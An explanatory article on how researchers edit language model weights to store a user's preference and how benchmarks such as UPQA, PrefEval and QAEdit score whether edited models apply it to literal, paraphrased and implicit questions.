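# Measuring whether an edited language model applies a stored preference to paraphrased and implicit questions

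## What is a preference edit, and what should it change?

A preference edit is a targeted change to a language model, usually to its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), meant to make the model answer in line with one stated user preference. The technique comes from model editing, a line of research on correcting a single fact in a model without retraining the whole model. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025) applied it to personal preferences in *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* and built a dataset, User Preference Question Answering (UPQA), to test the result. The usual alternative is to keep a note about the user and add it to the prompt. An edited model should not need the note.

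Suppose a user has told an assistant "I love to ride my bike", and a developer has edited the model to store that preference. If the user then asks "What's my hobby?", the question is literal because the user names the kind of preference directly, and a good answer is "cycling". "What do I enjoy doing in my free time?" is a paraphrased question with the same good answer. "What should I do this weekend?" is an implicit question, because the user isn't asking about the preference but a good reply depends on it. Just "cycling" would be an odd reply here. A better one might suggest a route, or a ride on Saturday and something else on Sunday, but if the user had just mentioned a broken wrist, it would leave out cycling. This question has no single right answer that can be written down in advance, which makes replies hard to score.

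### Writing a preference as a triple

Editing research represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is "is located in" and the object is Seattle. An edit keeps s and r and replaces o with a new object o*, say Paris. If the edit works, the model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle".

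Huang and colleagues use the same notation for preferences. In UPQA the subject is a word for the kind of preference, such as "hobby", and o* is the target answer, "cycling". Preferences fit this notation less well than facts do. An unedited model associates the Space Needle with Seattle, but it has no such association for a stranger's hobby, so the o that the edit replaces is whatever the model would otherwise have replied, which may be a guess or a statement that it cannot know. The triple also leaves out the user, except as the "my" in the question. An association between "hobby" and "cycling" that doesn't name the user makes sense only in a copy of the model that serves one person.

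The subject of an edit can also be chosen in different ways. *PERSONAEDIT* (Huang, Chen and Yen, 2026) edited a model with people's answers to opinion surveys. When a respondent answered "Worry a little" to a question about becoming the victim of a terrorist attack, the triple used "victim of a terrorist attack" as its subject, the rest of the question as its relation and "Worry a little" as its object. The subject is the topic of the opinion and appears in the survey question, whereas a UPQA edit attaches to a category such as "hobby", a word that does not appear in "What should I do this weekend?"

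Huang and colleagues then state what an edit should achieve. Call the original model $f$ and the edited model $f^*$. Each edit $e$ in a set of edits $\mathcal{E}$ has a set of questions $\mathcal{X}_e$ that it should affect and a set of target outputs $\mathcal{Y}_e^*$. All the affected questions together form $\mathcal{X}_{\mathcal{E}}$. The objective has two parts, a quantity to make as small as possible and a condition to respect:

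$$\text{minimise the average of } L(f^*(x), y^*) \text{ over all edits } e, \text{ with } x \text{ from } \mathcal{X}_e \text{ and } y^* \text{ from } \mathcal{Y}_e^*$$

$$\text{while keeping } f^*(x) = f(x) \text{ for every question } x \text{ outside } \mathcal{X}_{\mathcal{E}}$$

Here $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the reply gets further from the target. The edited model should give the target answer to every question within the edit's scope and behave exactly as before on every other question.

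Read strictly, this means that a question inside the scope gets the target answer and any other question gets the old reply. The weekend question fits neither case well, because the reply should change but need not become "cycling". The formula could allow this, since $\mathcal{Y}_e^*$ may contain any number of good replies, including whole itineraries. UPQA, however, stores a short target answer and some synonyms.

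### Where the scope ends

This objective depends on how $\mathcal{X}_e$ is defined. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. If the edit makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister, the scope includes rewordings of "Who is the UK PM?", as well as "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" and a true-or-false question about whether Theresa May holds the office. Some of these questions require reasoning, and their correct answers differ from the answer in the edit. Other questions closely resemble the edit but fall outside its scope.

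When an edit changes a fact, logic and the state of the world usually determine which other answers should change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) starts from the observation that changing one fact implies changes to related facts. For example, once Johnson is prime minister, May is not. A liking for cycling has no such implications, even for what someone plans to do on Saturday. It probably bears on "How could I get to work without a car?" and probably not on "What should I give my sister for her birthday?", though even that is arguable if the sister rides too. Two sensible people could disagree about which answers the preference should affect without either making a factual mistake.

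The scope of a preference edit should also depend on the stakes. PrefEval is a benchmark that tests whether a model follows a preference stated earlier in a conversation, and Huang and colleagues adapted it for editing. In one entry, a user with a severe peanut allergy asks for restaurants in Thailand; the adapted entry has "restaurants" as its subject and "peanut-free" as its target answer. Most people would want the scope of an allergy to be very wide. It should cover a request for a satay recipe, even if the request doesn't contain the word "restaurants", because missing the allergy there could do harm that forgetting someone's bicycle could not.

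Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous", so they use a dataset to define it through examples of inputs inside and outside the scope. In one of their test sets, which comes close to testing preferences, each edit sets an attitude that the model itself expresses, such as a positive one towards singing in the shower. "How do you feel about singing in the shower?" is inside the scope of that edit, and a question about the end of *Game of Thrones* is outside it. UPQA also uses examples to define what is inside the scope, with four kinds of question per preference, but it has no matching set of questions where the preference should not affect the reply. A UPQA score therefore depends on its makers' judgement of what a preference ought to affect, and it doesn't measure whether the preference also affects replies it shouldn't.

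### How the change gets into the model

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new answer. Constrained fine-tuning (FT-L) does this in a single feed-forward layer, the type of layer where editing researchers usually look for stored facts, and limits how much each weight can change. Researchers choose the layer by causal tracing. They garble the subject in the input, restore the model's internal states one at a time, and see which ones bring back the right answer.

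Fine-tuning with masking (FT-M) counts errors only on the tokens (the word pieces that the model reads and writes) of the target answer. The model reads the question as input but is not trained to predict it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added alongside them. It was still the slowest method that Huang and colleagues timed on a 200-entry subset of UPQA, averaging 13.6 seconds per edit, compared with 0.2 seconds for FT-M.

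Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), by Meng, Bau and colleagues, uses a formula to calculate the weight change. It treats one middle feed-forward layer as a lookup table in which the model's internal representation of the subject is the key. It searches for a value that makes the model produce the target answer, then changes the layer's weights so that the key returns that value.

ROME handles one edit at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to thousands at once with MEMIT, which solves for all the new associations together and spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters). *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that guards against collateral damage by restricting the change to directions that have practically no effect on the keys of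 knowledge worth preserving. Those keys typically come from 100,000 Wikipedia triples, so the method protects encyclopaedic facts, and it is unclear whether the protection extends to other content, such as advice about weekends. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the published editing scores but found that the method's advantage did not carry over uniformly to newer model families. Huang and colleagues tested neither MEMIT nor AlphaEdit on UPQA.

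GRACE, introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a component to one layer. This component stores a radius, a learned replacement value and the internal activation produced by the edited question. If a new question produces an activation within the radius of the stored one, the layer outputs the replacement value; otherwise it works as before. The radius explicitly sets the edit's scope as a distance inside the model. A larger radius applies the edit to more rewordings, but also to more unrelated questions.

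In-context editing (ICE in result tables) places the new statement in front of the question and leaves the model unchanged. It can still have side effects. In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how often GPT-J still ranked the correct answer above the newly inserted one when the question concerned a neighbouring subject. The unedited model did so in 83.2% of cases, but the figure fell to 37.9% when the new fact alone was added to the prompt. Adding 32 worked examples, some of which showed when to keep the old answer, raised it to 77.0%. The prompting baseline of Huang and colleagues consists of only a statement of the preference followed by the question.

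### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

The measures for judging an edit also come from work on editing facts. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues explain them with an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. Efficacy is success on the prompt used for the edit, so the model should now favour "baseball" as the completion of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Generalisation is success on other wordings, such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" Specificity means that other facts stay the same, so the model should still answer "basketball" when asked about Kobe Bryant's sport. Some papers call efficacy "reliability" and specificity "locality".

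Early tests used zsRE, a question-answering dataset from 2017. Meng, Bau and colleagues took 10,000 records from it, each with a fact, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact, and edited GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The unrelated facts were nearly useless for measuring specificity, because a randomly chosen fact is rarely close enough to the edit to be affected by it. The unedited model scored 24.2% on them, and every editing method scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. So they built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, each with paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the model should keep its old answer. On the same model, ordinary fine-tuning scored 100% on efficacy and 87.9% on paraphrases, but its score on the neighbours fell from 78.1% before editing to 40.4%, damage that had not shown up on zsRE. ROME scored 100%, 96.4% and 75.4% on the same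 three measures.

Efficacy is easy to test for preferences by asking "What's my hobby?" and checking the answer for "cycling". Generalisation is broader for preferences than for facts. In zsRE and CounterFact it covers rewordings with the same answer, whereas Huang and colleagues also count implicit questions and requests for product recommendations, such as "Any gear I should buy for my hobby?" Work on facts often treats the use of an edited fact in further reasoning as a separate property. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists it as portability, separate from generalisation, although *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts paraphrases and logically dependent questions under one definition. Combining them is risky for preferences, since a model may handle new wordings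 well and still never apply the preference. Separate scores for each question type are more informative than the averaged generalisation score of Huang and colleagues, which even includes the literal question.

Specificity has the weakest counterpart. The equivalent of the Kobe Bryant question could be "What's my sister's hobby?", to which an edited model should not reply "cycling". Huang and colleagues report no score for questions of this kind. They ran general tests of knowledge and reasoning before and after editing and found little change. Such tests help detect broad damage, but like the unrelated facts in zsRE, they contain almost nothing closely related to the edit.

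### Two meanings of "implicit"

The underlying profiles in UPQA state every preference outright ("I love to ride my bike"). When Huang and colleagues describe UPQA as covering both explicit and implicit preferences, the distinction applies to the questions. The PrefEval entries they adapted also state the preference directly.

Elsewhere, "implicit preference" can mean a preference that the user never states. Someone might ask where to lock up a bike near the station, then whether the 8:15 train takes bicycles, without ever mentioning a hobby. An assistant would have to infer the preference from these questions, so even the literal question "What's my hobby?" would be hard. Unstated preferences and indirect questions are separate difficulties that can occur together, and a good result on one is no evidence about the other. UPQA's implicit questions test whether a model uses a preference that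 is already known. Any inference has to happen before the edit, because someone must settle on "cycling" as the target answer to write into the model.

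## Where do the questions and target answers come from?

For UPQA, Huang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic, one sentence at a time about an invented person. For each sentence, Claude returned a subject, four questions and a target answer. Both the goal of each edit and the standard for judging its success therefore depend on how Claude interpreted a single sentence.

### From a persona sentence to a test entry

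The sentences come from Synthetic-Persona-Chat, a dataset of invented user profiles and conversations. Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*, built it from 4,723 self-descriptions in an older dataset, Persona-Chat. They grouped sentences about the same feature of a person and had a language model write a question for each group. For example, "I am a doctor" and "I am a truck driver" both answer "What is your job?" The model then wrote questions for categories the groups did not cover, which brought the total to 188, and wrote new self-descriptions in answer to them. The resulting collection has 10,371 sentences.

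More than half of the sentences began as answers to a question about a category, so literal questions in UPQA such as "What's my job?" ask for the same information again. The implicit questions have no such origin, so Claude had to invent them. UPQA uses only the self-descriptions from Synthetic-Persona-Chat, not its 20,000 conversations, where a trait may show only indirectly, as when a speaker mentions dropping off a son at school.

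Many of these sentences don't express a preference. Jandaghi and colleagues accept any tangible feature of a person, and Huang and colleagues' examples include "I have a dog" and "I work as a teacher". Literal questions about such facts are easy to mark, since "What's my job?" has one correct answer, but the target is less useful when the question is indirect. "How should I spend my summer break?" would be a natural implicit question for a teacher, yet hardly any good reply would contain the word "teacher".

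The table sets out what Huang and colleagues told Claude to produce, with the two UPQA entries that they print.

| Part of the entry | Instruction to Claude | Cycling entry | Ice cream entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona sentence | Copy it unchanged | "I love to ride my bike." | "My favorite food is ice cream." |
| Attribute type, which serves as the subject | Use the broadest suitable category | hobby | food preference |
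| Literal question | Include the exact category word | "What's my hobby?" | "What's my food preference?" |
| Paraphrased question | Reword the literal question naturally | "What do I enjoy doing in my free time?" | "What kind of food do I like best?" |
| Implicit question | Avoid the category word but lead towards the target | "What's a good way to stay active and get around town?" | "What should I have for dessert tonight?" |
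| Product question | Ask for a product without revealing the preference | "Any gear I should buy for my hobby?" | "Any products I should buy for my food preference?" |
| Target answer | Give one word or a short phrase | cycling | ice cream |

The last cell corrects the printed ice cream entry, which has the product question in the target field and no target answer. This looks like a mistake in preparing the example, since "ice cream" is the obvious answer to the literal question.

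The instructions required Claude to use the exact category word, which led to questions few people would ask, such as "What's my food preference?" Claude also had to choose one category per sentence, even when two fit. Jandaghi and colleagues give the example "I introduced my kids to scuba diving at a young age". The target would be "scuba diving" under "hobby" and "parent" under "family". Such choices probably come up more often with the newer sentences in Synthetic-Persona-Chat, which are about twice as long on average as the original ones. A target of one or two words also leaves out more of a longer sentence.

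Huang and colleagues collected over 1,000 preferences in this way, then sampled a subset with equal numbers from each attribute type so that the most common types would not dominate the average. They report results for ten types. Some of their comparisons use a balanced subset of only 100 entries, or about ten per type if it covers the same ten types. Equal numbers make sense for comparing editing methods, but they also give pets and food the same weight in the overall score, however often real users ask about either.

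### Nine wordings for each subject and target

An edit that ties "cycling" to the word "hobby" may fail when the user says "pastime". Huang and colleagues therefore had Claude generate clusters of nine wordings for each subject and each target. They checked the clusters by hand but mention no manual check of the questions. In their experiments, clustered edits, which use several wordings, scored higher on paraphrased and implicit questions than standard edits, which use one.

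In the cycling entry, the subject cluster contains pastime, interest, pursuit, activity, recreation, leisure activity, diversion, avocation and hobby. Some of these words are much broader than "hobby". A person's main interest might be their work or a new baby. An edit that attaches "cycling" to "activity" could also affect the reply when a teacher asks for a classroom activity.

Five of the target wordings are ordinary names for riding a bike: cycling, biking, bicycling, bike riding and riding a bicycle. The other four are "pedaling", "pedal pushing", "two-wheel travel" and "spinning wheels". "Two-wheel travel" could also mean motorcycling. "Spinning wheels" could refer to machines for making yarn, which is also a hobby, or to getting nowhere. If a user asked "What's my hobby?" and the assistant replied "Spinning wheels", the user would reasonably conclude that it had misunderstood, yet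 the phrase passed the manual check. Since Huang and colleagues intend the clusters for both editing and evaluation, the edit can teach the model a bad synonym and the test can then accept it as a correct answer.

The entry also has nine literal questions, one for each subject wording. Only "What's my hobby?" asks about the user. The other eight, such as "What's your favorite pastime?" and "What's your current pursuit?", ask about "you", which means the assistant when a user types the question. Training the model to answer "cycling" to these may therefore teach it to present cycling as its own hobby instead of the user's.

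*Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries* makes this kind of change on purpose, using self-referential statements based on psychological constructs to alter a model's own personality. In UPQA, it is hard to tell from the replies whether an edit has changed the model's own preferences or stored the user's. A model might suggest a weekend bike ride because it has stored the user's hobby or because it now professes a love of cycling itself. Asking both "What's my hobby?" and "What's your hobby?" would help to separate the two cases, because a model that has learned about the user should answer "cycling" only to the first. Huang and colleagues report no such comparison. The problem may not arise in a standard edit, if its single question is the one with "my". It matters more for clustered edits, which are the main technical contribution of their paper.

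One of the eight questions is about a favourite activity "to do on weekends". This is very close to "What should I do this weekend?", the example of an implicit question that Huang and colleagues gave Claude. If a hobby entry contains both, an edit that uses the first question connects the target with weekends before the test begins. The cycling entry doesn't have this overlap because its implicit question is about getting around town.

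### An implicit question that suggests its answer

The implicit question "What's a good way to stay active and get around town?" has a different weakness. Only a few forms of exercise, mainly walking, running and cycling, also get a person across town, so a model might well recommend cycling even without the edit. The question also shifts the topic somewhat, from leisure in the literal question to transport, and a person who loves riding forest trails may not want to cycle in traffic.

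Claude was following its instructions here, since Huang and colleagues wanted an everyday question that "still guides toward answers closely aligned with the target". For PrefEval, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) did nearly the opposite. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, they looked for questions to which a generic reply would probably violate the preference. For example, if someone who dislikes jazz asks what to see in New Orleans, an assistant that ignores the preference is likely to recommend jazz. Their labellers discarded questions that already agreed with the preference. They also collected replies from five models that hadn't been told the preference, and prioritised the questions where those replies violated it most often. The question about getting around town would probably not have been selected.

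In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to RealPref, a benchmark of preferences that emerge over long conversations. Their questions should not reveal the preference. They also try to avoid predictable preferences, such as a dislike of fast food, because a model could answer correctly using common sense alone.

One printed entry is not enough to tell how many UPQA questions give away their answers, but judging by the scores, most probably do so less than this one. When Huang and colleagues put the preference in the prompt and left the weights unchanged, the four models in their detailed comparison gave the target answer to between 1% and 5% of implicit questions. These figures should have been higher if the questions alone usually led to the target. Still, the fair measure of an edit is the gain over the unedited model on the same question.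 For a question like this one, that gain could be small even if the edited model always answers "cycling".

Some guidance in the question is useful, however, because a short target answer works only if the question leaves few other good replies. A narrower question makes it more reasonable to expect "cycling", but it also makes that answer weaker evidence that the model applied the stored preference. The ice cream entry shows what happens when the question is less narrow.

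### One target for several good replies

To answer "What's my food preference?", the assistant has to report something the user has said. If the user said they prefer ice cream, then "ice cream" and a few other ways of saying it are correct, while "lasagne" is wrong. A single target with synonyms covers nearly all the correct answers, so the literal question is easy to test and the result is easy to interpret.

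The question "What should I have for dessert tonight?" is a request for advice. Ice cream is a good suggestion, but the assistant could also suggest an affogato, a warm brownie with a scoop of vanilla, or a fruit tart if the user had ice cream yesterday. The tart might be the best reply, even though nothing in it matches the target. A generic list of ten desserts, however, would very likely include ice cream even if the model had no information about the user.

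The way that Huang and colleagues formalise an edit builds in this mismatch. They define the affected questions and the target outputs in their objective as

$$\mathcal{X}_e = I(s, r), \qquad \mathcal{Y}_e^* = O^*(s, r, o^*)$$

where $I$ generates the questions and $O^*$ gives the outputs. The question $x$ does not appear in the second definition. Every question about a preference therefore shares the same set of desired outputs, whether it asks what the user likes or what the user should eat tonight. A definition suited to implicit questions would need a separate set for each question, say $\mathcal{Y}_e^*(x)$. Someone would then have to decide which desserts belong in it.

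Adding synonyms doesn't solve this. Nine wordings of "ice cream" might include "gelato" and "frozen dessert", but not the fruit tart. The product question has the same problem. A cyclist who asks "Any gear I should buy for my hobby?" could get the excellent reply "a floor pump and a good set of lights", which contains none of the nine wordings of "cycling".

A test that accepts only the stored preference can mark good replies as wrong. Suppose an assistant knows that the user loves ice cream and suggests it on six evenings out of ten. On the other four it suggests something else for a good reason, perhaps because the user has a cold or has just bought strawberries. All ten replies are good, but the assistant scores 60%, while a model that suggests ice cream every evening scores 100%. Above a certain point, a higher score on implicit questions may mean that the model has become more repetitive.

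How serious this is depends on the kind of preference, which a UPQA entry does not record. Guo and colleagues distinguish four kinds and use them to decide whether a reply fits. For dessert, a positive preference means the user likes ice cream and has nothing against other desserts. An exclusive preference means the user accepts only ice cream. A relative preference might be for ice cream over cake, and a negative preference would be a dislike of ice cream, with anything else acceptable. Only the exclusive preference requires every dessert suggestion to be ice cream. "My favorite food is ice cream" is most naturally a positive preference, so the fruit tart is fine. Sentences such as "I love to ride my bike" also express positive preferences, so a single target is too strict for the kind of preference used as an example in UPQA.

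### A constraint as the target

PrefEval did not originally have target answers. In the public release, Amazon Science's *PrefEval Benchmark*, each entry with an explicitly stated preference consists of the preference, a question, and a sentence explaining why the question is hard to answer while respecting the preference. Zhao and colleagues started with about 10,000 preference-question pairs from Claude 3 Sonnet and cut them to 1,000, partly by hand. They judged replies with yes-or-no checks, such as whether the reply violates the preference, so they did not need to specify a correct answer.

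An edit needs a target answer, so Huang and colleagues reduced each entry to a subject and a target, such as "restaurants" and "peanut-free" for the traveller with the peanut allergy. They refer readers to an appendix for details, but the prompts printed there are for UPQA.

Unlike "cycling", the target "peanut-free" is a condition that the recommended restaurants have to meet, not an answer to the user's question. A reply could name three restaurants that cook without peanuts and never use the word, or it could wrongly call a kitchen peanut-free. With an allergy, there is still a good reason to name the constraint, since the user can then see that the assistant has taken it into account. The target word is an even less reliable sign of a good reply for the visitor to New Orleans. If someone reduced that preference to "attractions" and "jazz-free", the best reply might recommend a sculpture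 garden and a boat trip and never mention jazz.

The reduction also loses information. The original sentence gives the severity of the allergy and extends the ban to all peanut products. "Restaurants" and "peanut-free" would fit equally well if the user only disliked the taste. An edit built from these two items cannot teach the model to be more careful about an allergy than about a dislike, unless the method also uses the full sentence.

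These problems matter less for the PrefEval scores than they would for UPQA. On PrefEval, Huang and colleagues measured an acknowledgement rate, and the judge model received the user's preference along with the reply, so a reply could count as acknowledging the preference without containing "peanut-free". The target answer mainly determines what the edit puts into the model.

### Survey answers as targets

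The target can also come from a real person. In *PERSONAEDIT*, Huang, Chen and Yen took target answers from OpinionQA, a collection of answers to surveys on social and political topics. They chose 30 people who had taken part in all 15 rounds: ten whose answers the unedited model predicted well, ten whose answers it predicted badly, and ten from the middle. They used 300 of the questions that all 30 had answered for edits, and tested the model on each person's remaining answers, more than 700 for most of them.

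Google's Gemini 3 Flash picked out the subject of each question and wrote paraphrases, but the target answers came from the respondents. For example, the target for "victim of a terrorist attack" is "Worry a little" because the respondent chose that option. Taking the answer directly from the respondent avoids a possible problem with UPQA, where Claude might have read too much into a sentence, for example by turning a love of riding a bike into a hobby.

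The survey format also removes the confusion over "you". OpinionQA questions address the respondent ("How much, if at all, do you worry..."), and the edited model is supposed to answer as that person would. If its answers seem to present the respondent's worries as its own, the edit has worked as intended. An assistant that serves the respondent should instead take into account that the user worries a little about terrorism when, say, the user is planning a trip.

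OpinionQA avoids the problem of several acceptable answers, for both the edited and the test questions, because the survey respondent picked one option from a fixed list. The test questions ask for the same person's other opinions, which may or may not follow from the opinions in the edits, so they are not implicit questions in UPQA's sense. Huang, Chen and Yen acknowledge that choosing among fixed options does not capture more open-ended personalisation, such as long dialogues or preferences that change over time.

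Implicit questions can also have fixed options. PrefEval has a multiple-choice version in which one of four suggestions fits the preference and the other three conflict with it. The dessert question could become a choice between ice cream and three desserts the user dislikes. Guo and colleagues tried this format in RealPref and found that models scored far above the 25% expected from guessing. When they showed the models one suggestion at a time and asked whether it was suitable, scores were typically much closer to chance, which is 50% for that format. They suspect that models compare the four options and pick the odd one out, which could let a model choose correctly without knowing anything about the user. They consider this unavoidable for negative preferences, because the three wrong options all share the feature the user dislikes.

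## How is a reply marked as correct?

Researchers can mark an edit by the probabilities the edited model gives to possible answers, or by the reply it writes. They may call either result an efficacy score, even though the same edit can pass one test and fail the other.

### The top answer, or just a more probable one

Suppose edit $e$ should replace the old answer $o_e$ with the target answer $o_e^*$. Let $p^*(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the edited model gives to answer $y$ when the question is $x$. In a strict test, the target has to be the model's top answer. In a looser one, it only has to be more probable than the old answer:

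$$c_{\text{top}}(e, x) = \mathbf{1}\big[\, o_e^* = \arg\max_y p^*(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

$$c_{\text{pair}}(e, x) = \mathbf{1}\big[\, p^*(o_e^* \mid x) > p^*(o_e \mid x) \,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Either version of $c$ can go into the two scores:

$$\text{Efficacy} = \frac{100}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} c(e, x_e) \qquad\quad \text{Generalisation} = \frac{100}{\sum_{e} |Q_e|} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \sum_{x \in Q_e} c(e, x)$$

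Here $x_e$ is the question used for the edit, such as "What's my hobby?", and $Q_e$ is a set of other questions about the same preference.

These invented probabilities for "What's my hobby?" show how the tests can disagree:

| Answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| reading (old answer) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| gardening | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| cycling (target answer) | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| all other answers together | 0.43 | 0.25 |

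"Cycling" is now more probable than "reading", so the edit passes the looser test. It fails the strict test because "gardening" is even more probable, and a user who asks the question will most likely get "gardening". If every edit in a set had this result, the efficacy score would be 100% with $c_{\text{pair}}$ and 0% with $c_{\text{top}}$.

*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) describes the goal of a single edit as making the new response more probable than the original one. This is a reasonable test of whether an edit has moved the model in the right direction. It works less well for preferences than for facts, because the old answer may be a refusal, which can be worded in many ways. A model could say that it doesn't know the user's hobby in thirty different wordings, each with a probability of 0.03. "Cycling" at 0.05 would then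 be more probable than any one of them, although the model would refuse nine times out of ten.

UPQA entries don't include an old answer, so making this comparison would first require collecting replies from the unedited model. Huang and colleagues give no formula for efficacy, but they describe it as whether the edited model can generate the target answer, which is closer to the strict test.

### From probabilities to a written reply

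A model writes one token at a time, and the probability of an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

In ordinary use, the model writes the earlier tokens in this formula itself, which is called free generation or autoregressive decoding. If it makes a mistake early on, the rest of the reply builds on that mistake. With teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model would have written.

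Token match is the share of target tokens that the model predicts correctly. Suppose the target is "riding a bicycle", each word is one token, and the edited model would answer "playing chess" on its own. With teacher forcing, the tester counts "playing" as an error, then gives the model "riding" and checks its next prediction. "A" is easy to guess after "riding", and "bicycle" is easy to guess after "riding a". The model can therefore score two out of three on an answer it would never have given.

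Teacher forcing also limits the answer's length, since the model predicts only as many tokens as the target has. A tester can set the same limit in free generation by cutting the reply at the target's length. Either way, anything the model would have added after that point isn't scored.

String match is the simplest way to mark a longer reply. A program checks whether the reply is identical to the target or, less strictly, contains it. The tester can also give the question, the target and the reply to another language model, called a judge model, and ask whether the reply is correct.

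Suppose that a user whose only known hobby is cycling asks "What's my hobby?", and the edited model replies, "Cycling is your hobby, and so is fishing." If "cycling" is a single token, the marks are as follows:

| Rule | Part of the reply that counts | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing with token match | "Cycling" | 100% |
| Free generation, cut at the target's length, with token match | "Cycling" | 100% |
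| String match that requires an identical reply | Whole reply | Fail |
| String match that accepts the target anywhere | Whole reply | Pass |
| Judge model told to reject false additions | Whole reply | Fail |

The judge's mark is the most sensible here, because the user would wonder why the reply mentioned fishing. Token match can also be too harsh. "Your hobby is cycling" is a good reply, but it would score zero because it begins with "Your" instead of "Cycling".

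Teacher forcing doesn't affect this example because the target is one token, which the model has to predict from the question alone. UPQA targets are single words or short phrases, so teacher forcing would probably inflate their scores less than cutting the reply would.

### The drop from 96% to 38.5%

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of these choices on edits that correct facts. Their test, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions with known answers from the existing datasets TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and SimpleQA (short factual questions from OpenAI). GPT-4 picked out a subject for each edit and reworded each question to test generalisation.

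They edited each model only on questions it had answered incorrectly, about 10,000 to 13,000 per model, and restored the unedited model before each edit. The edits were therefore corrections a developer might want, whereas CounterFact inserts false statements.

The usual editing test gives the model the bare question, applies teacher forcing and counts matching tokens up to the target's length. Yang and colleagues compared this with ordinary question answering, in which they put an instruction before the question, let the model write until it produced a stop signal such as a full stop or a line break, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the whole answer. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat in the question-answering test, compared with about 96% in the usual test. FT-M scored highest at 61.1%, followed by ROME at 58.5%, while GRACE scored 1.2%.

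Little of this drop comes from harder questions. Yang and colleagues also marked edits from the older datasets both ways, and the average score over three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, compared with a fall from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit.

They ran controlled comparisons on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions to find out which conditions mattered most. The table shows their results for the three methods that Huang and colleagues also tested on UPQA. Each row changes one condition from the row above.

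| Condition changed | FT-M | ROME | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the usual editing test) | 100.0% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| An instruction precedes the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 41.2% |
| The model writes freely | 80.0% | 85.1% | 3.6% |
| A judge model replaces token match | 75.1% | 78.3% | 0.3% |
| The reply runs to a natural stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 0.0% |

GRACE lost more than half its score when the prompt included an instruction that was little more than "Please answer the question". This fits how GRACE works, since extra words can move the model's internal activation outside the radius stored for the edited question. Scores for FT-M and ROME fell most in the last step, when the reply no longer ended at the target's length.

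Natural stopping lowered scores even more when the model received the bare question. With free generation and a judge model, FT-M scored 100% when Yang and colleagues cut the reply at the target's length and 20.2% when they let it run on. ROME fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Adding the instruction lowers FT-M's score when the tester cuts the reply, but raises it from 20.2% to 52.8% when the model has to stop by itself, apparently because the instruction makes the model more likely to end its answer in time.

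Many of the failed replies begin with the right answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another correctly answered a question about the Indian parliament with "Mary Kom", then added a remark about Olympic boxing. FT-M may be prone to continuing past the answer because it trains only on the target tokens. Unless these include an end-of-reply marker, the training doesn't teach the model to stop after "cycling".

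The judge's instructions also affect these figures. Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to mark a repeated answer as incorrect, even if it was right the first time. FT-M's score of 20.2% therefore understates how often it stored the answer, since some replies failed only because of repetition. An assistant that replies "cycling cycling cycling" has clearly retained the preference, even though the reply is unusable. It would help to report two scores, one for whether the reply begins with the right answer and one for whether the whole reply is acceptable.

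These results show that a score near 100% in the usual editing test is weak evidence about what a user would see. They all come from single edits, and scores fall much further after many successive edits. They also concern facts, so we can't tell from them how far a preference score would drop.

Some newer work reports both kinds of test. Jung and colleagues found that after a long series of edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 91.2% on the edited prompts with teacher forcing and 60.4% with free generation. On reworded prompts, the free-generation score was slightly higher, at 51.4% against 49.7%. This may be because they used string matching for free replies, so a model could pass by giving the answer later in its sentence, whereas teacher forcing checks the first token.

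### How UPQA marks a reply

On UPQA, Huang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. They then searched each reply for the target by string match. If they found no match, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reply, so that small differences in wording would not count as errors. They list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

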